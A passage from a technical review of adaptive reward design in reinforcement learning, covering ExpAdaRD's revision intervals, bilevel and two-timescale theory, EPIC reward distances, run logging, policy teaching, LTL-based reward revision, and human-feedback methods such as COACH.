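Suppose each update closes a tenth of the gap between an estimate and its correct value. At ExpAdaRD's usual reward interval of 5, the learner makes an average of 2.5 updates between revisions. This closes only about 23 per cent of the gap, so its estimates still reflect several past reward functions. At an interval of 100, it makes 50 updates and closes more than 99 per cent of the gap. Frequent revisions do little harm if each one is small, but ExpAdaRD's reward can change sharply.

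When Devidze and colleagues revised the rewards less often, at intervals of 100 and 1,000, the variance fell without any loss of overall performance, though they give no figures. A plausible reason is that small random differences between learners can produce very different rewards, which then drive the learners further apart. This has fewer chances to happen when revisions are less frequent.

The trials suggest that the reward does not have to follow the policy closely in these tasks. At an interval of 1,000, the learner makes hundreds of updates using a reward that fits an old version of its policy. But the trials provide little evidence about the effect of outdated value estimates, because basic REINFORCE does not keep any. An interval of 5 might be much more harmful for a learner that relies on value estimates.

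Devidze and colleagues list possible instability among the limitations of their work and acknowledge that theoretical understanding of how adaptive rewards affect stability is limited. In 2026, Bahrpeyma still described the relationship between the rate of adaptation and the learner's stability as unresolved.

### Letting the reward move slowly

The closest theory concerns bilevel (two-level) reinforcement learning. At the upper level, a designer adjusts the reward's parameters $x$ to optimise an objective $f(x, \pi^*(x))$. At the lower level, a learner trains on that reward, and $\pi^*(x)$ is the policy it would reach if it trained to convergence.

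The obvious method is a nested loop, in which the learner trains almost to convergence after every small change to the reward. *PARL* (Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues, 2023) uses a version of this for rewards based on human preferences, with $K$ policy-gradient steps for each reward update.

*Two-timescale* updating avoids the inner loop by changing both the reward and the policy in every round, with much smaller steps for the reward. The reward changes so little between policy updates that the policy can stay close to its target. Suppose each policy update closes a tenth of the gap to that target, while changes to the reward move the target by 0.02 per update. The gap settles at $0.02/0.1 = 0.2$. If the reward moves half as fast, the gap halves.

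*A Two-Timescale Stochastic Algorithm Framework for Bilevel Optimization* (Hong, Wai and colleagues, 2020) proves convergence rates for this kind of method when the lower-level problem is strongly convex, meaning bowl-shaped with a single lowest point. If the upper-level problem is also strongly convex, the error after $K$ steps is of order $K^{-2/3}$. Reinforcement learning problems are generally not bowl-shaped, but the paper also proves that one kind of *actor-critic* learner, which updates a policy and value estimates together, approaches the best policy at a rate of $K^{-1/4}$.

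*A Hessian-Free Actor-Critic Algorithm for Bi-Level Reinforcement Learning* (Zeng, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) adds a changing reward to such a learner. The value estimates change fastest, the policy more slowly and the reward slowest. In one version, the reward's step size shrinks as $k^{-2/3}$ and the policy's as $k^{-1/2}$, where $k$ is the number of updates. After a million updates, the ratio of the reward's step size to the policy's is therefore a tenth of what it was at the start.

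To choose the direction of each reward step, the designer needs to know how the trained policy would respond. Chakraborty and colleagues calculate this from second derivatives, which are expensive to estimate. *Penalty methods* compare two policies instead. One maximises its return $J$ under the reward, and the other, $\pi^*_w$, also gives a small weight $w$ to the designer's objective. If the designer wants to minimise $f$, the slope is approximately

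$$\nabla_x f(x,\pi^*_w) + \frac{1}{w}\Big(\nabla_x J(x,\pi^*) - \nabla_x J(x,\pi^*_w)\Big).$$

A small $w$ makes the approximation accurate but magnifies sampling noise. With $w = 0.01$, any error in the difference grows a hundredfold. *Improved Sample Complexity Analysis For First Order Bilevel Reinforcement Learning* (Gaur, Saxena and Aggarwal, 2026) reduces this noise by evaluating both policies on the same rollouts, so most of the random error cancels.

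Ignoring how the policy responds to reward changes can lead to a worse solution. Zeng and colleagues tested their algorithm on a problem in which a designer places a goal on a 10-by-10 grid. An algorithm that alternated reward and policy steps without accounting for this response got stuck at a worse solution than theirs, and a nested-loop version of their algorithm also did worse.

### What the two-level theorems assume

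These theorems guarantee that the designer's objective approaches a *stationary point*, where its slope is zero. That may be only a local optimum. The accuracy $\epsilon$ in the table is the squared size of the slope, and the sample counts leave out logarithmic factors:

| Result | Learner | Main assumptions | Samples needed | Increase needed to halve $\epsilon$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chakraborty and colleagues | Softmax or tabular policy | PL condition, exact derivatives | Not given; $\epsilon$ falls as $1/T$ over $T$ reward updates | Not given |
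| Zeng and colleagues, constant entropy bonus | Finite states and actions | PL condition that depends on the bonus | $\epsilon^{-3}$ | 8 times |
| Zeng and colleagues, fading entropy bonus | Finite states and actions | The same condition, weakening over time | $\epsilon^{-10}$ | 1,024 times |
| Gaur and colleagues | Neural policy, continuous states, finite actions | Strong penalty for leaving a reference policy | $\epsilon^{-2}$ | 4 times |

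The *Polyak–Łojasiewicz* (PL) condition requires a fixed number $\mu > 0$ such that

$$\|\nabla J(\theta)\|^2 \ge \mu\,\big(J^* - J(\theta)\big)$$

for every policy, where $J^*$ is the best possible return. A learner far from its best return then always has a steep slope to follow and cannot get stuck on a plateau.

Chakraborty and colleagues state that common types of policy satisfy this condition, but Zeng and colleagues state that they do not. A simple example supports Zeng and colleagues. Suppose a softmax learner chooses between rewards of 1 and 0 and takes the better action with probability $p$. The squared slope is $2p^2(1-p)^2$ and the shortfall in return is $1-p$, so their ratio is $2p^2(1-p)$. This is 0.25 when $p$ is 0.5 but only 0.0002 when $p$ is 0.01. The ratio approaches zero as $p$ does, so no fixed $\mu$ works. The small slope at low $p$ also slows down learners that rarely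 try the best action.

Zeng and colleagues avoid this with an *entropy bonus*, an extra reward for keeping the policy random, which discourages probabilities close to zero. But the bonus also changes which policy is best. If it fades over time, the algorithm approaches a solution to the original problem, but with a much higher complexity of $\epsilon^{-10}$.

Chakraborty et al. and Zeng et al. also assume that the matrix of second derivatives never has a flat direction. With a softmax table it always has one, because adding the same number to every preference in a state leaves the policy unchanged. Taken literally, neither theorem covers a learner with a full softmax table, even though Zeng et al. use one in their analysis.

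Gaur and colleagues do not assume the PL condition, and they give an example where it fails even though the policy is smooth and every action has a positive probability. Their learner starts at a reference policy and is penalized for moving away from it. The penalty is strong enough to make the learner's problem bowl-shaped near the reference policy, and they prove that the learner stays in that region with high probability. They also assume that the value estimator's fixed features can represent the correct values for every reward and every policy in that region. This setup suits fine-tuning a policy that is already good, but an untrained learner usually has to move much further.

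Most of this work assumes the learner can adopt any policy. According to *Constrained Bilevel Reinforcement Learning via Approximate Lower-Level Responses* (2026), most existing analyses do not show whether their guarantees hold for learners whose policies must satisfy constraints.

None of these theorems applies directly to ExpAdaRD. They concern a reward that changes in small steps, while ExpAdaRD's reward can jump. They also concern a designer who judges a reward by the policy it would eventually produce. If the target policy is optimal, ExpAdaRD's invariance constraint already ensures that every allowed reward eventually leads to the best performance on the original task, so a designer maximizing final performance would find a slope of zero before making any revision. ExpAdaRD's teacher chooses between these rewards by how fast they improve the learner, which the two-level theorems do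 not measure.

### Choosing a reward interval

For a learner like the one in ExpAdaRD's experiments, revising the reward every 100 rounds is a better starting point than every 5. It needs a twentieth as many reward optimisations and gave steadier results. Revising every 1,000 rounds saves more computing, but the teacher should then design a reward before training starts instead of waiting for round 1,000.

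If the learner keeps value estimates, the interval between reward revisions should be long enough for them to settle. When each update closes a tenth of the gap, an estimate needs 22 updates to remove 90 per cent of the error. A learner that updates its policy every two rounds would therefore need at least 44 rounds between revisions. A task with many steps would probably need well over 100, because a change in value near the goal has to spread back through the earlier states.

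The interval between revisions can change during training. An untrained learner's policy often changes quickly, so early rewards go out of date sooner. Later, the teacher can revise less often, much as reward updates slow down relative to policy updates in two-timescale methods.

The teacher could also revise the reward only when the new one is clearly better. At each scheduled revision, it would score the current reward and the best new one against the learner's latest policy, and switch only if the new one scored higher by a set margin. This stops the reward from jumping back and forth between two almost equally good solutions, but it saves no computation. Devidze and colleagues did not test such a rule.

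It also makes sense to stop revising the reward before training ends, since the usual convergence results for the learner's algorithm apply again once the reward is fixed. The original reward is a natural choice for this last stage, because a learner that already reaches the goal regularly no longer has to find it by chance.

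## Testing whether the revisions helped

Devidze and colleagues tested ExpAdaRD on two small navigation tasks, ROOM and LINEK. In both, learners with revised rewards reached good behaviour sooner than learners with any of three fixed rewards. It is less clear how much of the gain came from fitting the rewards to each learner.

### The two tasks

ROOM is the grid of four rooms. The learner earns 10 for going right in the goal cell, which ends the run, and 0 for everything else. Going left or down in the bottom-left corner also ends the run. LINEK is a chain of locations with the goal at the right-hand end. Going right at the goal earns 10 only if the learner has already picked up a key further back.

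| | ROOM | LINEK |
|---|---|---|
| Actions | Up, left, down, right | Left, right, pick |
| Chance of a random action | 5% | 10% |
| Longest run | 30 steps | 30 steps |
| Values in the designed reward | 40, one per region and action | 15, one per tree node and action |
| Runs averaged | 40 | 30 |

The learner was tabular REINFORCE, with the same settings and a discount factor of 0.95 in both tasks. The teacher used an exactly optimal target policy. The experiments compared four rewards:

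- the original reward
- INVAR, a fixed reward that meets the constraints but ignores informativeness
- ExpRD, a fixed reward with the highest score on a criterion that ignores the learner's policy
- ExpAdaRD, with a revision every five rounds

INVAR is a weak baseline because it has no informativeness score. It treats all allowed rewards, including the original, as equally good, so its result depends on which one the solver happens to return.

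Each task had two settings. In one, the learner started by choosing all actions equally often. In the other, it started with one of five flawed policies. These chose suboptimal actions with probability 0.5 at various doorways in ROOM, and with probability 0.7 in various states in LINEK.

These probabilities are puzzling. Where only one of four actions is good, a learner that moves at random errs 75 per cent of the time, so an error rate of 50 per cent would be an improvement. In LINEK, the random learner errs 67 per cent of the time, so 70 per cent is hardly worse. The figures may refer to a single bad action rather than all of them, but the paper does not explain this.

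### What the learning curves show

According to Devidze and colleagues, ExpAdaRD "significantly" sped up learning compared with the other three rewards, and its lead was larger with the five different starting policies.

The paper presents these results as curves, without a table of episode counts or a statistical test, so it gives no speed-up figure to compare with the factor of 25 in the earlier ExpRD test. The bars on the curves show the standard error of the mean. With 40 runs, the standard deviation between learners is about six times the standard error, so individual learners vary much more than the bars might suggest.

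The paper also shows the designed rewards for three ROOM learners with different starting policies. By round 1,000, after 200 revisions, many of the values were already large, and the optimal actions, up and right, earned positive rewards. The teacher then kept adjusting the rewards to each learner's policy. The later snapshots come from rounds 2,000, 3,000, 100,000 and 200,000, with 19,400 revisions between rounds 3,000 and 100,000.

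A large change in the reward late in training doesn't necessarily mean that the learner still needs help. As the learner approaches the target policy, all the weights in the informativeness score shrink towards zero. But dividing every weight by 1,000 does not change which reward scores highest, so the teacher will set a reward of 10 or −10 even when the gain is negligible.

### Other explanations for the speed-up

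Unlike ExpRD, ExpAdaRD revises the reward, and it also uses a different informativeness criterion. The new criterion might have produced a better reward even without revisions. This could be checked by having the teacher design one reward for the starting policy and keep it throughout. Bahrpeyma recommends such experiments, in which the reward stops changing, and a comparison with the best fixed alternative.

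The size of the rewards is another possible explanation. REINFORCE changes its policy in proportion to the return, so larger rewards act like a larger step size. No return can exceed 10 under the original reward, but a run of 30 steps can return as much as 157 if a designed reward gives up to 10 at every step. A learner with the original reward might catch up somewhat with a larger step size, although no step size helps until it first reaches the goal. This matters less for the comparison with ExpRD, whose rewards could also reach 10 in its own tests. A fair test would tune the step size separately for each reward.

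The larger lead with varied starting policies fits the idea that adaptation helps but does not prove it. Those learners started with habits they had to unlearn, so any stronger teaching signal had more room to help.

The curves count only the learner's episodes, so they also leave out the work the teacher did to solve the task before training began. Both tasks are small enough for the learner to store a separate preference for every state and action. Devidze and colleagues suggest continuous environments as a next step.

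### Giving one learner another's rewards

None of the experiments separates the effect of adapting to a particular learner from the effect of changing the reward over time. Perhaps every ROOM learner benefits from rewards that first draw it through the nearest doorway and later concentrate on the last room. If so, a fixed schedule would work as well as a teacher who watches the learner.

The missing control is to give one learner the sequence of rewards that the teacher designed for another. Psychologists call a similar arrangement a *yoked control*: one animal gets food whenever a second animal earns it, whatever the first one does. For ExpAdaRD, the procedure would be:

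1. Train a donor with its own teacher and save each designed reward with its round number.
2. Start a new learner, the recipient, and give it the same rewards in the same rounds.
3. Compare the recipient with a learner that has the same starting policy but gets rewards designed for itself.

This is safe because every reward allowed for the donor is also allowed for the recipient. It also takes little memory, since a ROOM reward has 40 values and 40,000 rewards take up about 13 megabytes. The recipient needs no reward optimisation.

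Four groups of learners would separate the possible benefits:

| Rewards the learner receives | What this adds to the row above |
|---|---|
| The first reward designed for a donor with different habits, kept throughout | – |
| The full sequence designed for that donor | Change over time |
| The sequence designed for a donor with the same starting policy but different random choices | Fit to the learner's starting habits |
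| The sequence designed for the learner itself | Fit to the learner's own progress |

With five starting policies, there are 20 ways to pair a recipient with a donor that has different habits. Two runs of each pairing would match the 40 runs in ROOM, but that may be too few to detect small effects. If the standard deviation of learning time is half its mean, the average learning times of two groups of 40 runs must differ by about 22 per cent of the mean to be two standard errors apart.

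If the donor learns faster than the recipient, the recipient will get rewards meant for a stage it has not reached. Another group could instead get the reward the donor had when its original return matched the recipient's current one. If this worked as well as a personal teacher, the teacher would need to know only how well the learner performs, not its policy.

The last row may add little, since revising the reward every 1,000 rounds worked about as well as revising it every five. Fitting the reward to the learner's starting habits could still matter a great deal.

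### Measuring how much a reward has changed

Anyone monitoring a run needs to know how much each new reward function differs from the last. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) proposed a measure of this, the *EPIC distance* (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*. It ignores differences due to potential-based shaping, which can change every reward value without changing the best policies. Subtracting the values is a poor guide because it counts those differences.

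The calculation first removes any shaping from each reward. For a reward that depends only on the state and action, let $\bar r(s)$ be its average over the actions in state $s$, and $\bar r$ the average of $\bar r(s)$ over all states. The standardised reward for a move from $s$ to $s'$ is

$$C_R(s,a,s') = R(s,a) + \gamma\,\bar r(s') - \bar r(s) - \gamma\,\bar r.$$

If $\rho$ is the correlation between two standardised rewards over a chosen set of moves, the distance is

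$$D_{\text{EPIC}} = \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}.$$

It is 0 if the rewards differ only by shaping and a positive multiple, about 0.71 if they are uncorrelated, and 1 if they are exact opposites.

The earlier three-action example, with advantages of 0, −1 and −4, shows how the distance behaves. Suppose the teacher replaces the rewards 10, 9 and −10, and the calculation counts all three actions equally:

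| New rewards for best, middling and worst action | EPIC distance | Meets the invariance constraint? | Is the best action still best? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 4.5, −5 | 0 | No | Yes |
| 0, −1, −4 | 0.10 | Yes | Yes |
| 10, −10, −10 | 0.48 | Yes | Yes |
| −10, 10, −10 | 0.52 | No | No |

The distance is nearly the same for a harmless change (0.48) and one that makes the middling action best (0.52). It measures only the size of a change, so the teacher cannot tell from it whether the change is safe.

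EPIC also cannot measure how fast a learner will learn. The distance is 0 when every reward is halved, even though this halves the size of REINFORCE's updates. It is also 0 when potential-based shaping is added, which greatly sped up learning in the earlier four-rooms test. A log should therefore also record the largest change in any single reward value.

The set of moves should stay the same throughout a run. If it depended on the learner's policy, the distance between the same two rewards would change as the policy changed. Gleave and colleagues recommend covering all plausible moves, and on a small grid the teacher can include every possible one. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) points out that EPIC evaluates learned rewards on moves outside their training data, where their values may be wrong. ExpAdaRD avoids this problem because its teacher sets every value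 directly.

Gleave and colleagues also proved that if a learner adopts the best policy for reward $R_B$ instead of $R_A$, its loss under $R_A$ is at most

$$\frac{16\,K\,\lVert R_A\rVert_2}{1-\gamma}\,D_{\text{EPIC}}(R_A,R_B),$$

where $K$ measures how well the chosen moves cover those the two best policies make. With $\gamma = 0.95$, the factor $16/(1-\gamma)$ is 320. Even if $K\lVert R_A\rVert_2$ were only 1, any distance above about 0.03 would allow a loss of more than 10, the largest possible return in ROOM. The bound is therefore of little use for checking ExpAdaRD's rewards.

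EPIC gives no lower bound on the loss. The distances in *STARC* (2023) give both upper and lower bounds on the worst-case loss, and they predicted actual losses better than EPIC did in experiments. But the distance between two rewards that rank all policies the same way is still zero, so STARC cannot measure learning speed either.

### What to record during a run

A useful log has six entries at each checkpoint:

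- The return under the original reward. In a small task with known dynamics, the teacher can calculate it exactly. Otherwise, 100 test runs every 1,000 rounds add 10 per cent to the number of runs.
- The return under the designed reward, for the policies at the start and end of the interval. Both figures must use the same version of the reward, because a revision can change the return even when the learner's behaviour stays the same.
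- The EPIC distance from the previous reward and the largest change in any value.
- The change in the policy, $\frac{1}{2}\sum_a |\pi_{\text{new}}(a\mid s) - \pi_{\text{old}}(a\mid s)|$, averaged over the states the learner visits. A value of 0.1 means that a tenth of the probability has moved to other actions.
- The smallest slack in the invariance constraint, where slack is an action's advantage under the original reward minus its advantage under the designed reward.
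- The standard deviation of the original return across random seeds.

Zero slack is normal. The target policy's own action always has zero slack if that policy is deterministic, and the solution to a linear program usually meets several other constraints exactly. Slack that is negative by more than the solver's rounding error means the reward violates the constraint.

### Reading the log

In the invented log below, each row describes a different set of ten learners over one interval between revisions. The best original return in the task is 5. Arrows show the change during the interval, and the reward change is the EPIC distance from the previous reward.

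| Case | Original return | Designed return | Reward change | Policy change | Smallest slack | Spread over seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 → 2.6 | 20 → 34 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B | 2.0 → 1.1 | 20 → 48 | 0.35 | 0.15 | −1.4 | 0.6 |
| C | 0.1 → 0.0 | −60 → −12 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.1 |
| D | 2.5 → 2.4 | 18 → 31 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.9 |
| E | 3.0 → 3.0 | 25 → 25 | 0.55 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.5 |
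| F | 2.4 → 2.5 | 22 → 24 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0 | 2.5 |

Case A is healthy, because both returns are rising.

In case B, the learners collect more designed reward while getting worse at the task, and the negative slack explains why. The teacher should stop training and look for a fault, such as a region with the wrong cells in it. Slack can look normal even when the advantages used to calculate it are wrong, so the teacher should also recalculate a few advantages by running the target policy.

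In Case C, the designed return also rises without any success at the task, but the constraint holds. The learners may have found an early exit, such as the one in ROOM's bottom-left corner. If a learner's current behaviour earns many penalties, it can do better by ending the run quickly than by wandering on. The constraint compares actions with what the target policy would do next, so it does not prevent a learner that behaves much worse than that policy from temporarily favouring the exit. A fall in the average length of runs would confirm this. The teacher could then reduce the penalties near the exit.

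The learners in case D may be going back and forth between two rewards. To check, the teacher should measure the distance between the current reward and the one from two revisions ago. If it is close to zero, each revision is undoing the previous one, and the teacher should revise less often or require a larger gain in the score before switching.

In case E, the reward changed a lot but the learners hardly changed. The revision may have affected only actions they almost never take. If the original return were already close to 5, the same pattern would mean that training had finished.

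An average return of 2.5 in case F could mean that half the learners have mastered the task and the other half never reach the goal, so the teacher should look at each learner's curve. If the learners that fail all started from the same policy, the rewards probably do not suit that policy.

### Testing with a teacher who is wrong

Bahrpeyma recommends reporting three kinds of safety separately: whether the best policy stays the same, whether learning remains stable, and whether the information behind the reward remains accurate in the situations the learner reaches. The log covers the first with slack and the second with policy changes and the spread over seeds, but it includes no test of whether the teacher's information is accurate.

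To test that, Bahrpeyma suggests giving the learner deliberately faulty guidance. In ROOM, an experimenter could reverse the target policy's action in 5, 10 and then 20 per cent of cells, recalculate the advantages, and find the percentage at which ExpAdaRD's learners do no better than learners with the original reward. A separate test could add random errors to the advantages, since a teacher who must estimate them will make such errors even with a good target policy. The published experiments include neither test.

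## Revising the reward without knowing the best policy

ExpAdaRD's teacher knows the original reward, a good policy and the learner's current behaviour. Few real teachers know all of this. A parent can see what a child does but not what the child wants, and an engineer may recognise a finished task without knowing how to do it. Such teachers can still revise rewards, but without some of the checks that protect ExpAdaRD's learner.

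### When the learner has aims of its own

Suppose parents want their child to come straight home from school, but the child prefers the park. They can offer a treat for coming home, but they don't know how large it must be to outweigh the park. Zhang and Parkes (2008), in *Enabling Environment Design via Active Indirect Elicitation*, call this problem *policy teaching*. The teacher cannot see the learner's own reward $R(s)$ for each state, but can add an incentive $\Delta(s)$ of zero or more, within a budget, and then watch what the learner does. The learner always follows the best policy for $R + \Delta$, so the teacher has to discover what it wants rather than speed up its learning.

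Watching the child walk to the park shows which place it prefers, but not by how much. To find out, the parents have to offer it a reward for coming home. Suppose they know the park is worth between 0 and 8 units more to the child than going home. They guess 4 and offer slightly more than that. If the child still goes to the park, the true figure must be above 4, so they guess 6 and raise the offer to slightly more than 6. If the child now comes home, they can stop, even though they know only that the figure is between 4 and about 6.

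With many states, the hidden reward is a list of numbers, and each observation rules out some of the possible lists. If the learner responds to an incentive by following policy $\pi$, its reward must satisfy

$$(P_\pi - P_a)(I - \gamma P_\pi)^{-1}(R + \Delta) \ge 0$$

for every action $a$. Here $P_\pi$ and $P_a$ contain the probabilities of moving from each state to each other state under $\pi$ and under action $a$. The rest of the expression is the value of every state. The states that $\pi$ leads to must therefore be worth at least as much, on average, as those that any other action leads to.

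These conditions are linear, so the remaining candidates form a region with flat sides. If the teacher always guesses the region's centre of mass, each failed offer removes at least $1/e$ of its volume, or about 37 per cent. Zhang and Parkes prove that the number of rounds is then at most

$$|S|\,\log_b\frac{R_{\max}}{\delta}, \qquad b = \frac{1}{1 - 1/e} \approx 1.58, \qquad \delta = \frac{\varepsilon(1-\gamma)}{2\gamma},$$

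where $|S|$ is the number of states, $R_{\max}$ limits the size of the hidden reward and $\varepsilon$ is the margin by which the target policy must beat the alternatives. With $\gamma = 0.7$, $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $R_{\max} = 4$, the bound is about 16 rounds per state, or 1,600 rounds for 100 states.

In practice, the teacher may need far fewer rounds. Zhang and Parkes needed about ten on average in a simulated advertising network with up to 100 states. They used a quicker rule to choose their guesses, and they prove only that the process eventually ends under this rule. *Policy Teaching Through Reward Function Learning* (Zhang, Parkes and Chen, 2009) extends the method to teachers who see only part of the learner's behaviour or want to influence only part of it.

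All this assumes the teacher has a target policy. The parents might instead know only how much they like each outcome, and want the best behaviour their budget allows. *Value-Based Policy Teaching with Active Indirect Elicitation* (Zhang and Parkes, 2008) shows that this problem is NP-hard even when the teacher knows the learner's reward, so no fast method is likely to solve every case. With a known reward and a chosen target policy, by contrast, the teacher only has to solve a linear program. On simulated walks home with up to 16 states, the paper's best method found the best incentives and proved they were optimal in fewer than 7 rounds on average. But the computing time grew quickly, from about 20 seconds with 16 states to between 4 and 7 minutes with 20.

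In policy teaching, the teacher cannot check an invariance constraint in advance, because part of the learner's reward is hidden. The teacher has to rely on observing the desired behaviour. That behaviour may last only as long as the incentives do. A child given treats to stay away from the park still likes the park, and will go back when the treats stop.

The method also assumes that the learner doesn't think ahead. A child who realises that refusing leads to better offers might turn down a treat they would otherwise accept. Zhang, Chen and Parkes, in *A General Approach to Environment Design with One Agent*, consider a teacher who cares only about the behaviour and a learner who prefers any incentive to none. If the learner is patient enough, it still ends up doing what the teacher wants, because it doesn't want the teacher to give up. But this result doesn't limit how much incentive the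 teacher ends up providing.

### When the teacher can measure progress

A teacher who controls the whole reward may still not know a good policy. *Adaptive Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning* (Kwon, ElSayed-Aly and Feng, 2025) replaces the target policy with a formal description of the task. In the paper's running example, a robot on a grid must collect an orange flag and a blue flag, in either order, without touching a yellow one. The teacher writes this as a formula in *linear temporal logic*, a language for statements about what happens over time. A program turns the formula into a diagram of stages and gives each stage a distance $d$ from completion. The distance is 2 with no flags collected, 1 with one, 0 with both, and 15 after touching the yellow flag.

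The obvious choice is to reward the learner for each reduction in distance, but an incomplete route can then have a higher return than a complete one. In the example, the robot can reach the blue flag in 10 moves, but then runs out of time before reaching the orange one. It can instead reach the orange flag in 16 moves and the blue one 4 moves later. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the incomplete route has a return of $0.9^9 \approx 0.39$, while the complete one has a return of only $0.9^{15} + 0.9^{19} \approx 0.34$.

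The teacher therefore checks the learner every $N$ episodes. If its success rate is below a threshold, the teacher finds the best stage that the learner's policy reaches and adds a large number $\theta$ to the distance of that stage and of every stage further from completion:

$$d_k(q) = \begin{cases} d_{k-1}(q) + \theta & \text{if } q \text{ is no closer to completion than the best stage reached} \\ d_{k-1}(q) & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

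The new reward for moving from stage $q$ to stage $q'$ is $d_k(q) - d_k(q')$, but it never drops below its original value. The reward for moving between two stages that both received the extra $\theta$ stays the same, so the change raises only the reward for getting past the point where the learner is stuck. If the robot has been stopping after one flag and $\theta$ is 100, the reward for the first flag is still 1, but the reward for the second is now 101.

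Kwon and colleagues also tried a version that penalises the learner for every move on which it stays in the same stage. The returns for three routes are:

| Route | Progress reward | After one revision | With penalty | With penalty, after one revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue flag, then out of time | 0.39 | 0.39 | −1.15 | −0.52 |
| Orange flag, then blue flag | 0.34 | 13.85 | −1.33 | 12.97 |
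| Straight to the yellow flag | 0 | 0 | −0.69 | −0.35 |

At first, the penalty makes it best to fail immediately, because touching the yellow flag ends the run. Each revision also divides the penalty's weight by $\theta$. After one revision, the complete route is best under both versions.

Kwon and colleagues prove that if $\theta$ is large enough, a finite number of revisions produces a reward with an optimal policy that gets as far through the task as any policy can. $\theta$ must be larger when the learner can succeed only late or rarely. In the worst case, it must exceed $\sigma/(p\,\gamma^{H-1})$, where $\sigma$ is the return that the better policy has to make up, $p$ is its chance of success and $H$ is the maximum length of a run. With the example's shortfall of 0.046, a policy that always succeeds, but only at the end of a 100-step run, would require a $\theta$ of about 1,600.

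Such large rewards can favor a policy that rarely finishes, because under the theorem a stage counts as reached if the policy has *any* chance of reaching it. If finishing earns 10,001 and the first flag earns 1, then, ignoring discounting, a one-in-ten-thousand chance of finishing is worth as much as always collecting one flag. This reward is therefore unsuitable for a teacher who prefers reliable partial success.

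The experiments covered four environments: an office grid, a taxi grid, a box of floating balls that the learner must touch in order, and HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot. Each environment had a deterministic version, a noisy version, and an infeasible version in which part of the task was impossible. Kwon and colleagues ran each method ten times. They compared their rewards with three methods that used potential-based shaping and were based on *reward machines*, which also track the stages of a task.

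In most of the deterministic environments, learners with the revised rewards completed the task every time and reached the maximum return. Their advantage was clearest in the infeasible environments, where the reward-machine methods failed to learn effectively. The exception was the noisy office, where two of the reward-machine methods did better. Kwon and colleagues suggest that the learner with the revised rewards got stuck fetching coffee from the nearer machine, which made the rest of its route longer.

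It is less clear that the rewards had to change during training. In the flag example, a teacher could have set the rewards to 1 and 101 from the start. For longer tasks, the teacher could make each stage worth far more than the one before. The closest comparison was with a fixed reward of 1 for every step of progress, which usually did worst but matched the revised rewards on HalfCheetah. Its stages were all worth the same, so this comparison doesn't separate the effect of revising the reward from that of making later stages worth more.

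In the feasible taxi and ball tasks, learners did better with longer intervals between reward revisions, because they had more time to explore before the reward changed. In the infeasible versions, longer intervals delayed convergence. Kwon and colleagues suggest starting with an interval equal to the total training time divided by the number of stages.

Without a target policy, the teacher cannot calculate advantages, so it cannot apply ExpAdaRD's invariance constraint. But the formula still defines success, so the teacher can count how often the learner succeeds. The teacher could use this count to detect a learner that collects reward without finishing the task, but not one that finishes it in a way the formula should have ruled out.

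### Why people praise an action and later criticise it

When a person gives the reward by hand, it tends to change during training even if nobody plans a revision. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) demonstrated this with a virtual dog, which online workers trained to reach a goal quickly without walking through certain cells. The workers rated every step on a scale from −50 (a mild electric shock) to +50 (praise and treats).

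The dog's behaviour was scripted. For two episodes it walked straight through the forbidden cells ("bad"), took a safe detour ("alright") or took the shortest safe route ("good"). In the third episode, every dog took the detour. If people judged actions only against the task, they would have given the first step of that episode about the same rating in all three groups:

| Earlier behaviour | Mean rating of the same step | Median |
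|---|---|---|
| Bad | +9.8 | +24 |
| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 |

The workers praised the step when it was an improvement and criticised it otherwise. MacGlashan and colleagues therefore model feedback as the advantage over the learner's current policy, $A^\pi(s,a)$. In the earlier example with actions worth 0, −1 and −4, suppose the learner takes the worst action 90 per cent of the time and each of the others 5 per cent. The middling action then has an advantage of +2.65. If the learner later takes the best action 90 per cent of the time and each of the others 5 per cent, that advantage falls to −0.75. ExpAdaRD's informativeness criterion makes the same kind of comparison with the learner's current policy.

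The model is only roughly right. A dog that repeats its usual detour has neither improved nor got worse, so under the model its feedback should be about zero, but the workers gave it −18.3. They seem to have compared the dog's route with the ideal route as well as with its past behaviour.

A learner that treats such feedback as a fixed reward may average the two ratings of the middling action, get +0.95, and wrongly conclude that the action is good. Relabelling old actions would not help, because no formula gives the rating the person would assign them now.

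COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), the algorithm of MacGlashan and colleagues, uses each piece of feedback $f$ to adjust the policy directly:

$$\Delta\theta = \alpha\, f\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s).$$

If $f$ equals the advantage on average, this is an ordinary policy-gradient step, and the learner converges to a local optimum. *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (2021) proves convergence under advantage feedback for E-COACH, a variant that applies feedback to earlier actions as well as the latest one.

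MacGlashan and colleagues also tested COACH on a small wheeled robot that chose an action every 33 milliseconds. With COACH, the robot learned five behaviours, such as following a ball, in under two minutes each. TAMER, an older method that estimates a reward from the feedback and picks the action with the highest estimate, learned only the three simpler ones. In one demonstration, the trainer had taught the robot to stay still near the ball by giving many quick rewards. One more reward for staying still was smaller than their total, so it lowered TAMER's estimate and the robot drove off. With COACH, any positive feedback makes the robot more likely to repeat the action. The only trainer was one of the paper's authors, so the test doesn't show how well COACH works for people unfamiliar with it.

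The convergence result also requires the person to judge each action by its long-term consequences relative to the learner's current policy, which is difficult. The learner has no original reward to check the feedback against, so it cannot detect errors that way.

### How often experts write the wrong reward

Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, tested how well people write reward functions when they have a clear measure of success. They recruited 30 people with experience in reinforcement learning, most of them doctoral students, and gave each an hour to train a learner on a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The learner's score was the number of steps, out of 200, on which it was not hungry, but it could eat only when it was not thirsty.

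A reward function for this task had only four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. Even so, 16 of the 30 participants submitted a reward whose best policy failed at the task in at least some layouts. One participant gave −1 for being hungry and thirsty, 0.3 for being only hungry, −0.35 for being only thirsty and 1 for being neither. The learner's best policy was then to stay by the water and drink forever, earning 0.3 each time.

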